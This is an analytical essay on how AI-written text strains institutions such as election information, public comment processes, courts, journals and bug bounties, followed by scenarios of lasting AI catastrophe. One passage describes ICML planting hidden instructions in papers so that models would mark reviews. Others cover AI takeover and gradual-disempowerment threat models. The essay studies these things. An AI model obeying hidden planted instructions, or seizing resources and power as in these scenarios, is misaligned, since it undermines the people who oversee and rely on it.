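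Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested part of this argument in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) by examining 78 cases of AI use in elections from a database kept by *Wired*. Half were not deceptive. In Venezuela, for instance, journalists used AI-generated newsreaders to avoid reprisals from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that the creators who did intend to deceive could have made similar content cheaply without AI, for example by hiring an impersonator. They also cited the News Literacy Project, which found that false claims about the 2024 election used "cheap fakes", such as misleadingly edited videos, seven times as often as AI.

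Jackson and Conroy reached a similar view in *Apocalypse later?* in autumn 2024, writing that people had treated most deepfakes more like memes than credible evidence. Simon and Altay reviewed the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and again found little sign that AI had changed results.

The 2026 midterms support the sceptics. Recorded spending on AI-generated advertisements was more than 3,000 times higher than in 2024, and there was no obvious disruption. Sceptics had previously been able to examine only much smaller increases in supply.

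But the argument from demand is strongest when people choose what to read. Someone who searches for a candidate's name and sees a false AI summary wasn't looking for misinformation. Neither was a listener in Bangui whose local station broadcasts Russian talking points, or a TikTok user whose feed shows a video from an unfamiliar candidate. In these cases the message arrives through a channel people already use, so the operator doesn't need to build an audience. The sceptics' argument probably holds for another 9,000 articles on unknown websites, but it applies less to a false summary at the top of a search page.

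### Distrust, denial and effects too small to see

Another reply to the sceptics is that the main harm may be distrust. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed British participants a deepfake of Barack Obama. It deceived relatively few, but many were unsure whether it was real, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. The communication researcher Saifuddin Ahmed told CNA that a gradual loss of trust in institutions may be a bigger threat than changed votes, and that election results can't measure it. According to The Soufan Center (2026), some hostile states see such mistrust as a goal in itself.

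Fakes also make it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake, an effect that lawyers Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent a crowd at an airport. Jackson and Conroy point out that thousands of people were there and journalists took their own pictures. Few events have so many witnesses, and a similar denial would be harder to refute if the only evidence were one recording of a private conversation.

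Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues ran experiments with more than 15,000 Americans to test whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. The denials won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake video was rare. Denials of video may work better now, but it would take a new experiment to show that.

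Distrust is hard to attribute to AI, because trust in many institutions was falling long before chatbots. Simon and Altay argue that alarm about AI can also make people doubt reliable information. NHPR reports that about 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms, although there is hardly any evidence that they did. Some extra doubt is healthy, since people who stop believing anonymous videos on X are harder to deceive. But those who stop believing official election results become easier to mobilise against them.

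It is also difficult to detect small effects on a large population. One of the few studies to try examined Russia's Twitter campaign during the 2016 American election, in which people wrote the posts. As Schroeder and colleagues note, it found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and that exposure had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. As with the Facebook experiment, that leaves room for a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two randomly assigned groups of voters in a close race, a researcher needs roughly

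people in each group = 3.92 / effect²

Detecting an effect of 2 percentage points would require about 9,800 people in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.2 points, the upper estimate for Fox News's influence on the national vote in 2000, would require about 980,000. Collecting information about voters, such as how they voted before, can reduce these numbers considerably. But most studies of influence operations have only a few thousand participants and can't assign exposure at random, so they can't distinguish an effect as large as Fox News's from no effect.

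## Institutions that receive more AI-written text than they can check

Overloading an institution takes less ability than swaying voters, because the AI doesn't have to change anyone's mind. If an office must read everything it receives, even a pointless letter takes up its staff's time.

AI-written text can overburden an institution just by looking worth reading. Officials, editors and employers have long treated a fluent, well-organised letter as a sign that the writer made an effort, but a language model can produce one in seconds. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied this change in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), using job applications on Freelancer.com. Before ChatGPT, employers there favoured applicants who tailored their cover letters to the job, and those applicants tended to be better workers. Afterwards, employers could learn much less from the letters. In a simulated market where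 letters carried no information, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Very weak models can pass as people in short official correspondence. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. He submitted them through the federal website, where they made up more than half of all comments, and later withdrew them. People who tried to tell the GPT-2 comments from human ones were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2023) sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3. The legislators answered 17.3% of the students' emails and 15.4% of GPT-3's.

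### Government as a loop

In a March 2026 draft, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe government as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, people send in votes, comments, petitions and lawsuits. In the processing stage, officials and judges turn these into decisions. In the feedback stage, they explain the decisions in a form people can understand and contest, which influences what people send in next.

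Two of the draft's seven failure modes concern excess text. The first is congested bureaucracy, in which staff receive more submissions than they can read and decide on. Writing a comment or an appeal used to take enough effort to keep the number manageable. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give an example from before chatbots of how easily requests can overwhelm an office. After the 2020 election, activists requested so many public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. The law requires many agencies to process such requests, so they can't ignore them.

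The second is epistemic flood, the verification gap at the scale of a whole society. Journalists, platforms and officials have to find a false claim, trace it, check it and get a correction to the people who saw it, while more claims keep arriving. Even an unconvincing fake takes up their time. In March 2022, a crude fake video of President Zelensky calling on Ukrainians to surrender fooled few people, but his government still had to refute it in the first weeks of the invasion.

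Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that none of the failure modes they describe requires AI to fully automate human work or thought. Making the model safer doesn't remove the problem, because institutions can be overwhelmed by submissions that are all honest, polite and relevant. They give the example of a consultation that checks everyone's identity. If all the participants use AI to write their comments, no comment is fraudulent, but officials can no longer judge from a comment's length or polish how much the participant knows or cares.

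The draft analyzes mechanisms and doesn't measure how close any agency is to failing. A simple queue model gives some idea of how suddenly one could fail.

### A queue near its limit

Suppose an office can handle 100 filings a day on average. Filings arrive at random, and some take longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, which assumes one filing is handled at a time, the long-run average is

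time to completion = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 90 arrivals a day, the average filing is finished 0.1 day after it arrives, or about 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. With 99 arrivals, it takes a full day, so a 10% increase in filings makes the average time ten times as long. With 110 arrivals, there is no stable average because the backlog grows by 10 filings a day. After a year of 250 working days, 2,500 filings are waiting, and a new one waits 25 working days.

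Delays can grow even if the number of filings doesn't. If staff spend 10% longer on each filing because they now have to check that its sources exist, capacity drops to about 91 a day. With 90 filings arriving a day, the average time then rises from 0.1 day to 1.1 days.

A single burst of filings can also create a backlog that lasts for years. An office that can process 100 filings a day and normally receives 90 has room for only 10 more. If 20,000 extra filings arrive at once, clearing them takes 2,000 working days, or about eight years. In practice, staff would group near-identical filings and answer each group together, but AI makes this harder because it can word every filing differently.

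The same formula suggests that a fairly small increase in capacity would fix the delay. To bring the wait back to 0.1 day, an office with 110 arrivals a day needs a capacity of 120, which is 20% more than it originally had. It could hire people or use AI to summarise filings. People may also stop filing if they expect a long wait. The breakdown would therefore be permanent only if arrivals kept growing faster than the office could add capacity, or if the legislature refused to pay for the increase.

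### Public comments

The largest known flood of comments happened without chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) consulted the public on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A pro-repeal campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people without their consent. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

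The number of comments no longer meant anything, but the commission could still decide. Its chairman, Ajit Pai, had said that the substance of comments mattered more than their number, and the commission repealed the rule by three votes to two. James later obtained more than $4.4 million in penalties from three companies that had supplied fake comments. Simple software had caused the problem, but it took four years for the commission to get advice on handling it. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended ways to handle mass and falsely attributed comments, such as using software to group identical ones.

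In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, considered two rules that would have added fees to new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. It normally receives a handful of comments on an item. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), it received more than 20,000 comments opposing these rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

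It isn't certain that AI wrote any of the comments. CiviClick's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that AI did not write them. He had told Campaigns & Elections that the company contacted more than half a million people in the region to get the messages. The agency's check was inconclusive. Planning Magazine reports that the agency contacted about 175 of the people listed as senders and only five replied, three of whom said they had not sent the comment. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of listed senders who would deny sending a comment could be from about 15% to 95%.

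It is also unclear whether the comments decided the vote. People inside the agency thought the comments almost certainly influenced it, and the result would have been reversed if two members had changed sides. But almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and one board member said she voted no because of the cost to households. An elected board might well have rejected a charge on water heaters after a few hundred genuine letters.

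A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a business group campaigned against limits on gas appliances using Speak4, another platform that advertises AI-written letters. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written letters sent in their names, and the group denied using AI. The campaign involved only dozens of comments, according to *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that regulators there have since recommended delaying the rules and that the group claimed victory. Dozens of letters are too few to overwhelm an office, so any effect they had came from officials taking them for the views of residents.

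California changed its law fairly quickly. Senate Bill 1159 forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a public agency, and it no longer requires agencies to treat messages from bots as if people had sent them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). The second provision matters for records requests as well as comments. State law gives agencies ten days to respond to each request, and the city of Vacaville says that AI-generated requests have slowed its answers to residents. Both houses passed the bill with no votes against it, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and it became law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026).

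The South Coast case shows a gap in the law. If CiviClick's chief executive is right that people wrote the letters, a ban on impersonation by AI would not have applied to them, although older fraud laws might. Agencies will also struggle to enforce such a ban if they can't tell which letters a machine wrote. The vote stands, but South Coast is still recovering. It is revising its comment process and considering a check that each sender is human.

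### Courts

Lawyers have to support their arguments with earlier court decisions, and language models sometimes invent decisions that look real. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known case, two New York lawyers submitted a brief with six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. A judge fined them and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of cases in which a court found or suspected that someone had relied on invented decisions. By spring 2026 it held more than 1,200 cases, most of them from the United States. He said in 2025 that he had gone from adding about two cases a week to two or three a day.

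These models performed below the level of a competent non-expert, who would at least have checked that a decision existed. Usually the other side's lawyer or the judge notices the invented decisions, and the main damage is wasted time, but some get through. In 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because the trial judge had signed a lawyer's draft that relied on nonexistent decisions. That October two federal judges told the Senate that they had withdrawn orders containing serious errors, which their staff had used AI to draft.

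Courts needed few new rules because lawyers were already responsible for what they sign. Some judges now require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked its output. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed such a rule but dropped it in 2024 after lawyers objected that their existing duties were enough. Charlotin's count has kept growing even as fines have increased, so deterrence has at best slowed the problem.

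This evidence suggests that courts are under strain but still functioning. American state courts alone receive tens of millions of cases a year, so 1,200 over three years is very few, even if most invented citations go unnoticed. Checking whether a cited decision exists is easy to automate. Checking whether a real decision supports the argument takes longer, and software is less reliable at it. Charlotin's database can't show whether courts are receiving more filings overall, which would add more to the backlog.

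### Journals and conferences

Scientific publishing depends on unpaid reviewers, and AI affects both the papers they receive and the reviews they write. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) analysed about two million preprints, which are papers posted before formal review. Authors who seemed to have started using language models went on to post about 36% to 60% more papers than similar authors who had not, depending on the preprint website.

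Fluent writing also stopped being a sign of a better paper. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published later in a journal, but among papers written with AI, they were less likely to be. An editor who decides which papers to read first by how well they are written would therefore now be misled. Detecting AI use from word choice is error-prone, though, and people who adopt a new tool may already be planning to write more.

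Reviewers may be tempted to have a model write a plausible review of a paper they haven't read. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, examined about 75,800 reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in late 2025. It classified 21% of them as fully AI-generated, compared with 1% of the submitted papers. The conference had received about 19,500 papers, up from about 11,600 a year earlier, though the field was also growing quickly for other reasons. A review that only sounds careful does more harm than a late one, because the editor doesn't know that the reviewer didn't check the paper.

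In October 2025, the preprint server arXiv began requiring computer science surveys and opinion papers to be reviewed by a journal or conference before it would accept them. It had been receiving hundreds of surveys a month, many of which its moderators considered little more than annotated bibliographies. The rule reduces the moderators' work but moves some of the checking to reviewers who already have too much to do. It also makes honest researchers wait months to share a survey on arXiv.

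In 2026, ICML, another machine-learning conference, caught some of its reviewers using AI after they had agreed not to. The organisers had added instructions to the papers, hidden from human readers, that made a language model include telltale phrases in its review. They then rejected 497 papers by these reviewers. The method works only until reviewers learn to remove the hidden text. Both conferences kept operating, and nobody has yet measured whether they now accept worse papers.

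### Software bug reports

The clearest example of an institution abandoning its old rules is the small project behind curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. A handful of people maintain it, mostly in their spare time. From 2019, the project offered rewards of hundreds or thousands of dollars for valid reports of security flaws, and senders lost nothing if a report was wrong. If the reward is $1,000 and an AI-written report has a 1% chance of being right, sending it earns $10 on average.

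Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* in July 2025 that about a fifth of the vulnerability reports curl had received that year were what he called AI slop. Only about 5% of all reports identified a real vulnerability, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. Three or four people looked at each report, each spending between half an hour and three hours on it, so a false report could take up to 12 hours of work. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl, so even about two reports a week were enough to strain the team.

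Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments, but it kept accepting reports. By April, Stenberg wrote that the slop had almost disappeared. Instead, he was receiving so many good reports, almost all written with the help of AI, that he was spending hours a day on them.

The loss of the reward and better models may both have contributed to that change, and their effects can't be separated. The first flood of reports came from people who used AI that was worse than a competent amateur at finding flaws and didn't check its claims. The second came from tools that found real flaws, often as well as a good professional could. These better tools solved the problem of false reports but left the maintainers with more work. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewarded reports about widely used free software, paused new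 submissions in March 2026, partly because AI was helping people find flaws faster than maintainers could repair them.

The curl project recovered in the sense that it still finds and fixes flaws in its software, but it lost a way to pay outsiders for useful work, which also deprived honest researchers of that income.

### What the defences cost honest users

Institutions have five main ways to keep the volume down.

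| Defence | What it stops | What still gets through | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Invented names and stolen ones | Real people who send text they haven't read | Less privacy, and exclusion of people without documents |
| Fees or deposits | Careless submissions in bulk | Well-funded campaigns | Exclusion of people with little money |
| Quotas | Many submissions by one person | Campaigns that recruit many senders | Limits on people with several good submissions |
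| Penalties | Carelessness by people with a reputation or licence to lose | Anonymous or foreign senders | Fear of punishment for an honest mistake |
| AI screening | Crude machine text | Edited or paraphrased text | False accusations |

Identity checks suit consultations best, because stolen names were the worst feature of the American cases. An agency can contact a random sample of senders instead of checking everyone. If it gets 100 replies, it can estimate the share of false comments to within about 10 percentage points, whether it received 2,000 comments or 2 million. Hardly anyone replied to South Coast, but an agency could avoid that problem by requiring senders to confirm their address when they submit a comment. Sampling doesn't help a court, because it has to decide every case.

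A flat fee is badly suited to public comments. In 2017, the broadband industry's campaign spent $4.2 million on 8.5 million comments, or about 50 cents each, so a one-dollar fee would have deterred many ordinary people before it stopped a company. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, had to close submissions for about three weeks in February 2023 after receiving some 500 machine-written stories. He refused to charge a submission fee because it would have shut out writers who couldn't afford it.

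A refundable deposit is fairer where someone can eventually judge whether a submission was good. Suppose curl had asked for $20 with each report and returned it if the flaw was real. The sender with a 1% chance of a $1,000 reward would then lose about $10 per report on average, while a researcher who is right half the time would gain $490. A deposit would not suit public comments, because no one can judge whether an opinion is valid.

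Quotas can leave nearly everyone unaffected. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, limited each lead scientist to six applications a year from September 2025, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Few scientists had ever submitted more than six in a year. California's law sets a looser limit. According to the Los Angeles Times, it lets real people use ChatGPT to improve a letter as long as the volume and frequency of their messages are consistent with ordinary participation.

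Screening for AI-written text can lead to many false accusations even if the detector is accurate. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 comments are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It flags 1,800 machine comments and 160 human ones. Non-native English speakers may be overrepresented among those 160 people. Weixin Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. Newer detectors are probably much better, but even a perfect one would flag a resident who had asked a chatbot to correct her grammar.

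Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that agencies under pressure will add complicated forms and paid fast lanes, which favour people with money and time. They propose changing how the public takes part instead. In 2024 Taiwan asked 447 randomly chosen citizens, in 44 online groups, what to do about advertisements with deepfakes of famous people. An AI system combined their proposals the same day, and a law based on them passed. Such advertisements fell by 94% within a year. Choosing members by lot prevents a campaign from flooding the panel, but residents who aren't chosen have no way to tell it about something nobody thought to ask.

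### Destruction, adaptation and access

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. They are mainly concerned with what happens inside an institution that adopts AI. As Hendrix (2026) explains in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, the harm they describe does not depend on misuse.

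They argue that AI erodes expertise, because people who let a machine think for them don't pass on what they know to the next generation. They also argue that it short-circuits decisions by removing the points at which somebody might reflect, object or refuse. Their third charge is that it isolates people, who get used to a machine that accommodates them and become less willing to put up with colleagues and rules.

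The first two charges make the obvious defence, using AI to process the extra text, look riskier. A court that receives too many briefs can have AI summarise them, and a conference can have AI review its papers. This shortens the queue, but judges may stop noticing weak arguments and young researchers may never learn to review. The federal judges whose staff drafted faulty orders are a small example. In the queue model, using AI this way would count as higher capacity, because the model measures only how many filings an office completes, not how well it handles them.

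Still, "destroys" is far too strong a word for what the cases show. According to a review by Paul Horwitz in Jotwell, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI-assisted institutions with how institutions should work and overlook how badly many of them work already. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to an imperfect chatbot is often no help at all. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Perlman's school is enthusiastic about AI, which gives him an interest in the question, and he used Claude to draft his reply, but neither fact makes his objection wrong.

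Horwitz thinks it partly misses the point, because institutions consist of norms and relationships as well as their results. But he adds that the decline Hartzog and Silbey describe began before AI, and compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire. This fits the 2017 comments and the Maricopa County records requests, which exposed the same weaknesses without the use of a language model.

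Some evidence also suggests that AI lets more people take part. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says in its analysis *SB 1159* (2026) that AI has made public participation easier by helping people draft comments. Kusumegi and colleagues found that output increased most among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. Many of them presumably had good results but found it hard to write them up in English, so fluent prose had never been a fair test of their effort.

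California had a new law about 15 months after the South Coast vote, and curl ended its rewards about two years after Stenberg first complained publicly about AI reports. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that an overloaded institution has less capacity left for reform. None of the institutions described here has reached that stage. Curl's rewards and arXiv's open submission of surveys ended, so their old rules failed, but the work they supported continues. This disruption is small, but it would be large if a court system or a benefits office had to stop hearing ordinary people to keep functioning.

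Wider access can itself cause overload. If the nine extra filings a day in the queue example come from tenants who previously could not contest an eviction, the office takes ten times as long because it is now hearing from people it was meant to serve. Screening them out would shorten the wait but unfairly exclude them again. Hiring more clerks would cost money that the office had saved while those tenants could not file.

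## Scenarios of lasting catastrophe and the judgement of experts

A volunteer project that stops paying for bug reports, or an agency that has to rewrite its comment rules, is nowhere near a catastrophe. Writers have had to rely on scenarios to get from damage of that size to something a civilisation can't recover from. A scenario can show that an outcome is possible, but not how probable it is. It can also make the outcome feel likelier than it is, because details make a story easier to picture even though each one is another thing that has to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a possible break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some estimated the probability of a break, and others the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break. The second group gave the higher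 probability, which can't be right, because every case of an invasion together with a break is also a case of a break.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* distinguishes three kinds of lasting catastrophe: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and an irreversible loss of human influence over the future. It points out that a claim of severe disruption is much weaker than a claim of any of these, and that evidence for one step on a pathway to catastrophe doesn't support the later steps.

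### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

The philosopher Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two routes to lasting catastrophe. On the decisive route, a single superintelligent system causes the disaster. Her example is Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It seizes computing power, uses that to seize more, and becomes harder to stop with each gain until it controls the factories and power grids it needs. On the accumulative route, many AI systems each do limited damage to some part of society. The damage interacts and weakens society's ability to repair itself, until society collapses under a shock it could once have survived. She compares this to the way individually trivial greenhouse gas emissions add up to a significant total.

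Her scenario is set in 2040 and called "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its harms. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens constantly, and people censor themselves. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% hold more than 70% of the world's wealth.

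These harms then make one another worse. Someone who has fallen for one piece of propaganda is easier to deceive with the next. Citizens resist surveillance, so governments increase it. Automated trading systems react to each other and magnify swings in markets that unemployment and trade conflict have already unsettled.

The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts crash the financial markets, and protests and riots follow. Because years of fakes have taught people to distrust official information, governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under conditions they weren't built for. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help each other, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

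Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of how quickly a local crisis can become global. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads but poor evidence that it is permanent, since most economies and supply chains recovered within a few years. Connections between countries can also help with recovery. In April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and most customers had it back by the next morning, partly because France and Morocco supplied electricity. However, Kasirzadeh's argument is about societies that are less healthy than these were.

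She says that the hypothesis still needs dynamic models and tests against historical data. A very simple model shows what it has to assume. Let damage run from 0 to 100, where 100 is complete collapse. Each year AI adds some new harm, and society repairs part of the existing damage. If it always repaired the same share, damage would level off and steady harm would never cause a collapse. The hypothesis therefore requires that a damaged society also gets worse at repairs, for example

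new damage = damage + harm − r × damage × (1 − damage/100)

where r is the speed of repair in a healthy society. With r = 0.4, the results are as follows.

| New harm each year | Level at which damage settles | Sudden shock needed for collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 11 | 77 points |
| 9 points | 34 | 32 points |
| More than 10 points | It never settles | None |

At 9 points of harm a year, society looks damaged but stable, yet the shock needed to destroy it is less than half as large as at 4 points. This illustrates the accumulative hypothesis. However, nobody knows the real values, and a society with 4 points of harm a year could last for centuries.

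### "Slopworld 2035"

Kasirzadeh's scenario contains some very capable AI. "Slopworld 2035", a 2025 story with commentary by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, is about AI that is worse than the people it replaces.

The scenario begins when a company called Vastum buys an architecture firm, dismisses 99% of its architects and offers customers a chatbot that seems to design buildings. The chatbot only fills in a form, which a conventional program turns into a plan assembled from ready-made rooms. When a customer gets frustrated, badly paid workers in India secretly take over. A developer uses the service for a block of flats and gets one with no boiler room, permanent mould and ruinous cooling bills. He still makes more money than he would have with real architects, because the service is so cheap and the residents bear most of the costs. Vastum loses money, but investors keep funding it in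 the hope that the AI will improve.

In one profession after another, companies replace experts whether or not the replacement works, because the economy depends on enthusiasm for AI. Experts who object look as if they are protecting their jobs. The companies control much of the media, politicians own shares in them, and journals start accepting AI-written papers. Schools and universities replace teachers with chatbots. AI finally reaches human level mainly because people have become worse at thinking, an outcome similar to the knowledge collapse in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

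Then airports dismiss 90% of air traffic controllers, and planes crash. Blackouts and shortages become common, and the companies blame saboteurs. Finally, a Vastum enthusiast in charge of military reform connects an AI early-warning system to the nuclear launch system. The warning system has passed more than a million hours of simulations, and a chatbot has assured the chief executive ten times that it is safe. The warning system mistakes a group of balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

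The early steps have real counterparts. Titotal describes a freelance translator whose client began sending her machine translations to "proofread" at a lower rate, although correcting them took nearly as long as translating from scratch, so the client saved money at her expense. Titotal also describes an American eating-disorder charity that planned to replace its helpline staff with a chatbot. The charity soon withdrew the chatbot after it advised people to lose weight, but the translator's client had no comparable reason to stop.

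The last step also has a partial precedent. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning a false alarm. Warning systems can make this mistake without AI. In the story, war breaks out because somebody removed the person who could doubt the warning. Governments have reason to keep that person, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though their statement isn't binding.

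Titotal thinks the scenario very unlikely. It requires better AI than existed in early 2025 and a public much more willing to accept it. Investment might run out first. Many people already distrust technology companies, so titotal would expect a backlash and new laws long before society reached the later stages. A small group of rich people would need an extraordinary degree of control to prevent this.

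Titotal nevertheless considers this scenario likelier than the usual stories of a superintelligent takeover, because the AI only has to be good enough to fool people and can be well-meaning. Better AI doesn't necessarily reduce the risk if people's trust in it grows faster than its ability. That last point holds up best, while some of titotal's evidence for slow progress is out of date. For example, titotal cited the poor results of language models on olympiad mathematics, but models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad a few months later.

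### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to lasting catastrophe on which, unlike in the previous two scenarios, everything may seem to work. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to run, so they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly cooperative. AI could remove that need, and people's deliberate steering would then be much less effective.

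About 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies produce what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, people lose those wages, and production may shift towards what the owners of AI, or the AI systems themselves, buy. Companies that insist on human control lose out to competitors that don't.

States would change in a similar way. A government that depends on taxes has to care whether its citizens are productive and willing to pay. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can more easily ignore its citizens. Rulers have also always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Automated forces would not refuse, and automated surveillance could stop a revolt before it started.

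Culture is the third system. Harmful ideas have so far needed human followers, and a movement that destroyed its followers tended to die with them. Ideas that AI systems can write, pass on and learn from wouldn't need human followers to survive. The paper's small example is "Sydney", the moody personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. People wrote about it online, the articles entered later training data, and unrelated models could imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

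Kulveit and colleagues think that using one of these systems to correct another can backfire. For example, if AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them, they depend on a government that no longer needs them. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but decide nothing. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

"Gradual" describes the speed of this process, not the ability of the AI. The argument about wages, taxes and armies depends on AI that can replace most human labour, which means matching trained workers in most occupations. Partial automation may even raise wages at first, as in a simplified model that the paper illustrates. Wages in that model collapse only when very few tasks still need people. The cultural part can start much earlier. A chatbot can be somebody's main company without being a brilliant friend, because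 it is always available and patient.

### How much ability each step needs

The three scenarios are easier to compare if each step is labelled as possible with AI of ordinary ability, requiring more capable AI, or depending mainly on human decisions. The labels are judgements, and some steps could fit two.

| Scenario | Step | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulative | Fakes and propaganda ruin public debate | Ordinary ability |
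| Accumulative | Governments watch everyone | Human decisions |
| Accumulative | Automation removes nearly 40% of jobs | More |
| Accumulative | A cyberattack cuts power on three continents | More |
| Accumulative | Unrest grows into war | Human decisions |
| Slopworld | Chatbots impress customers who can't judge the work | Ordinary ability |
| Slopworld | Companies dismiss experts and drown out critics | Human decisions |
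| Slopworld | Officials let an AI system launch nuclear weapons | Human decisions |
| Slopworld | The system mistakes balloons for missiles | Ordinary ability |
| Gradual disempowerment | People rely on AI for company and culture | Ordinary ability |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces most human labour | More |
| Gradual disempowerment | States stop needing taxpayers and soldiers | More |
| Gradual disempowerment | Companies use their wealth to prevent limits on AI | Human decisions |

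In every scenario, AI of ordinary ability can do some of the damage, but it can't cause the catastrophe by itself. Only the cultural part of gradual disempowerment can happen without AI that does most people's jobs. The scenario in *Slopworld* can reach its catastrophic ending with mediocre AI, but only if people make a series of terrible decisions they could have avoided.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires only some shock to a weakened society, so a war, a pandemic or a solar storm could replace the cyberattack in her story. Without the attack, the pathogens and the mass unemployment, the rest of the story needs only ordinary AI and human decisions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly lists the competence of the AI as "variable" for accumulative risks, although the one pathway it draws in detail begins with AI capable enough to displace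 workers. Removing those steps from Kasirzadeh's story also makes AI one cause among many. In Rwanda, radio accounted for perhaps a tenth of the participation in a genocide that other people had organised. Ordinary AI would probably play a similar part in an accumulative collapse, and historians would disagree about whether it had mattered.

### People who fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes things worse but none that makes them better. In his view, both describe a society that slides towards disaster without real opposition, whereas people have resisted disruptive technology before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI and won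 rules on its use. Jedlička adds that AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently, and a global collapse or loss of control would have to happen in all of them.

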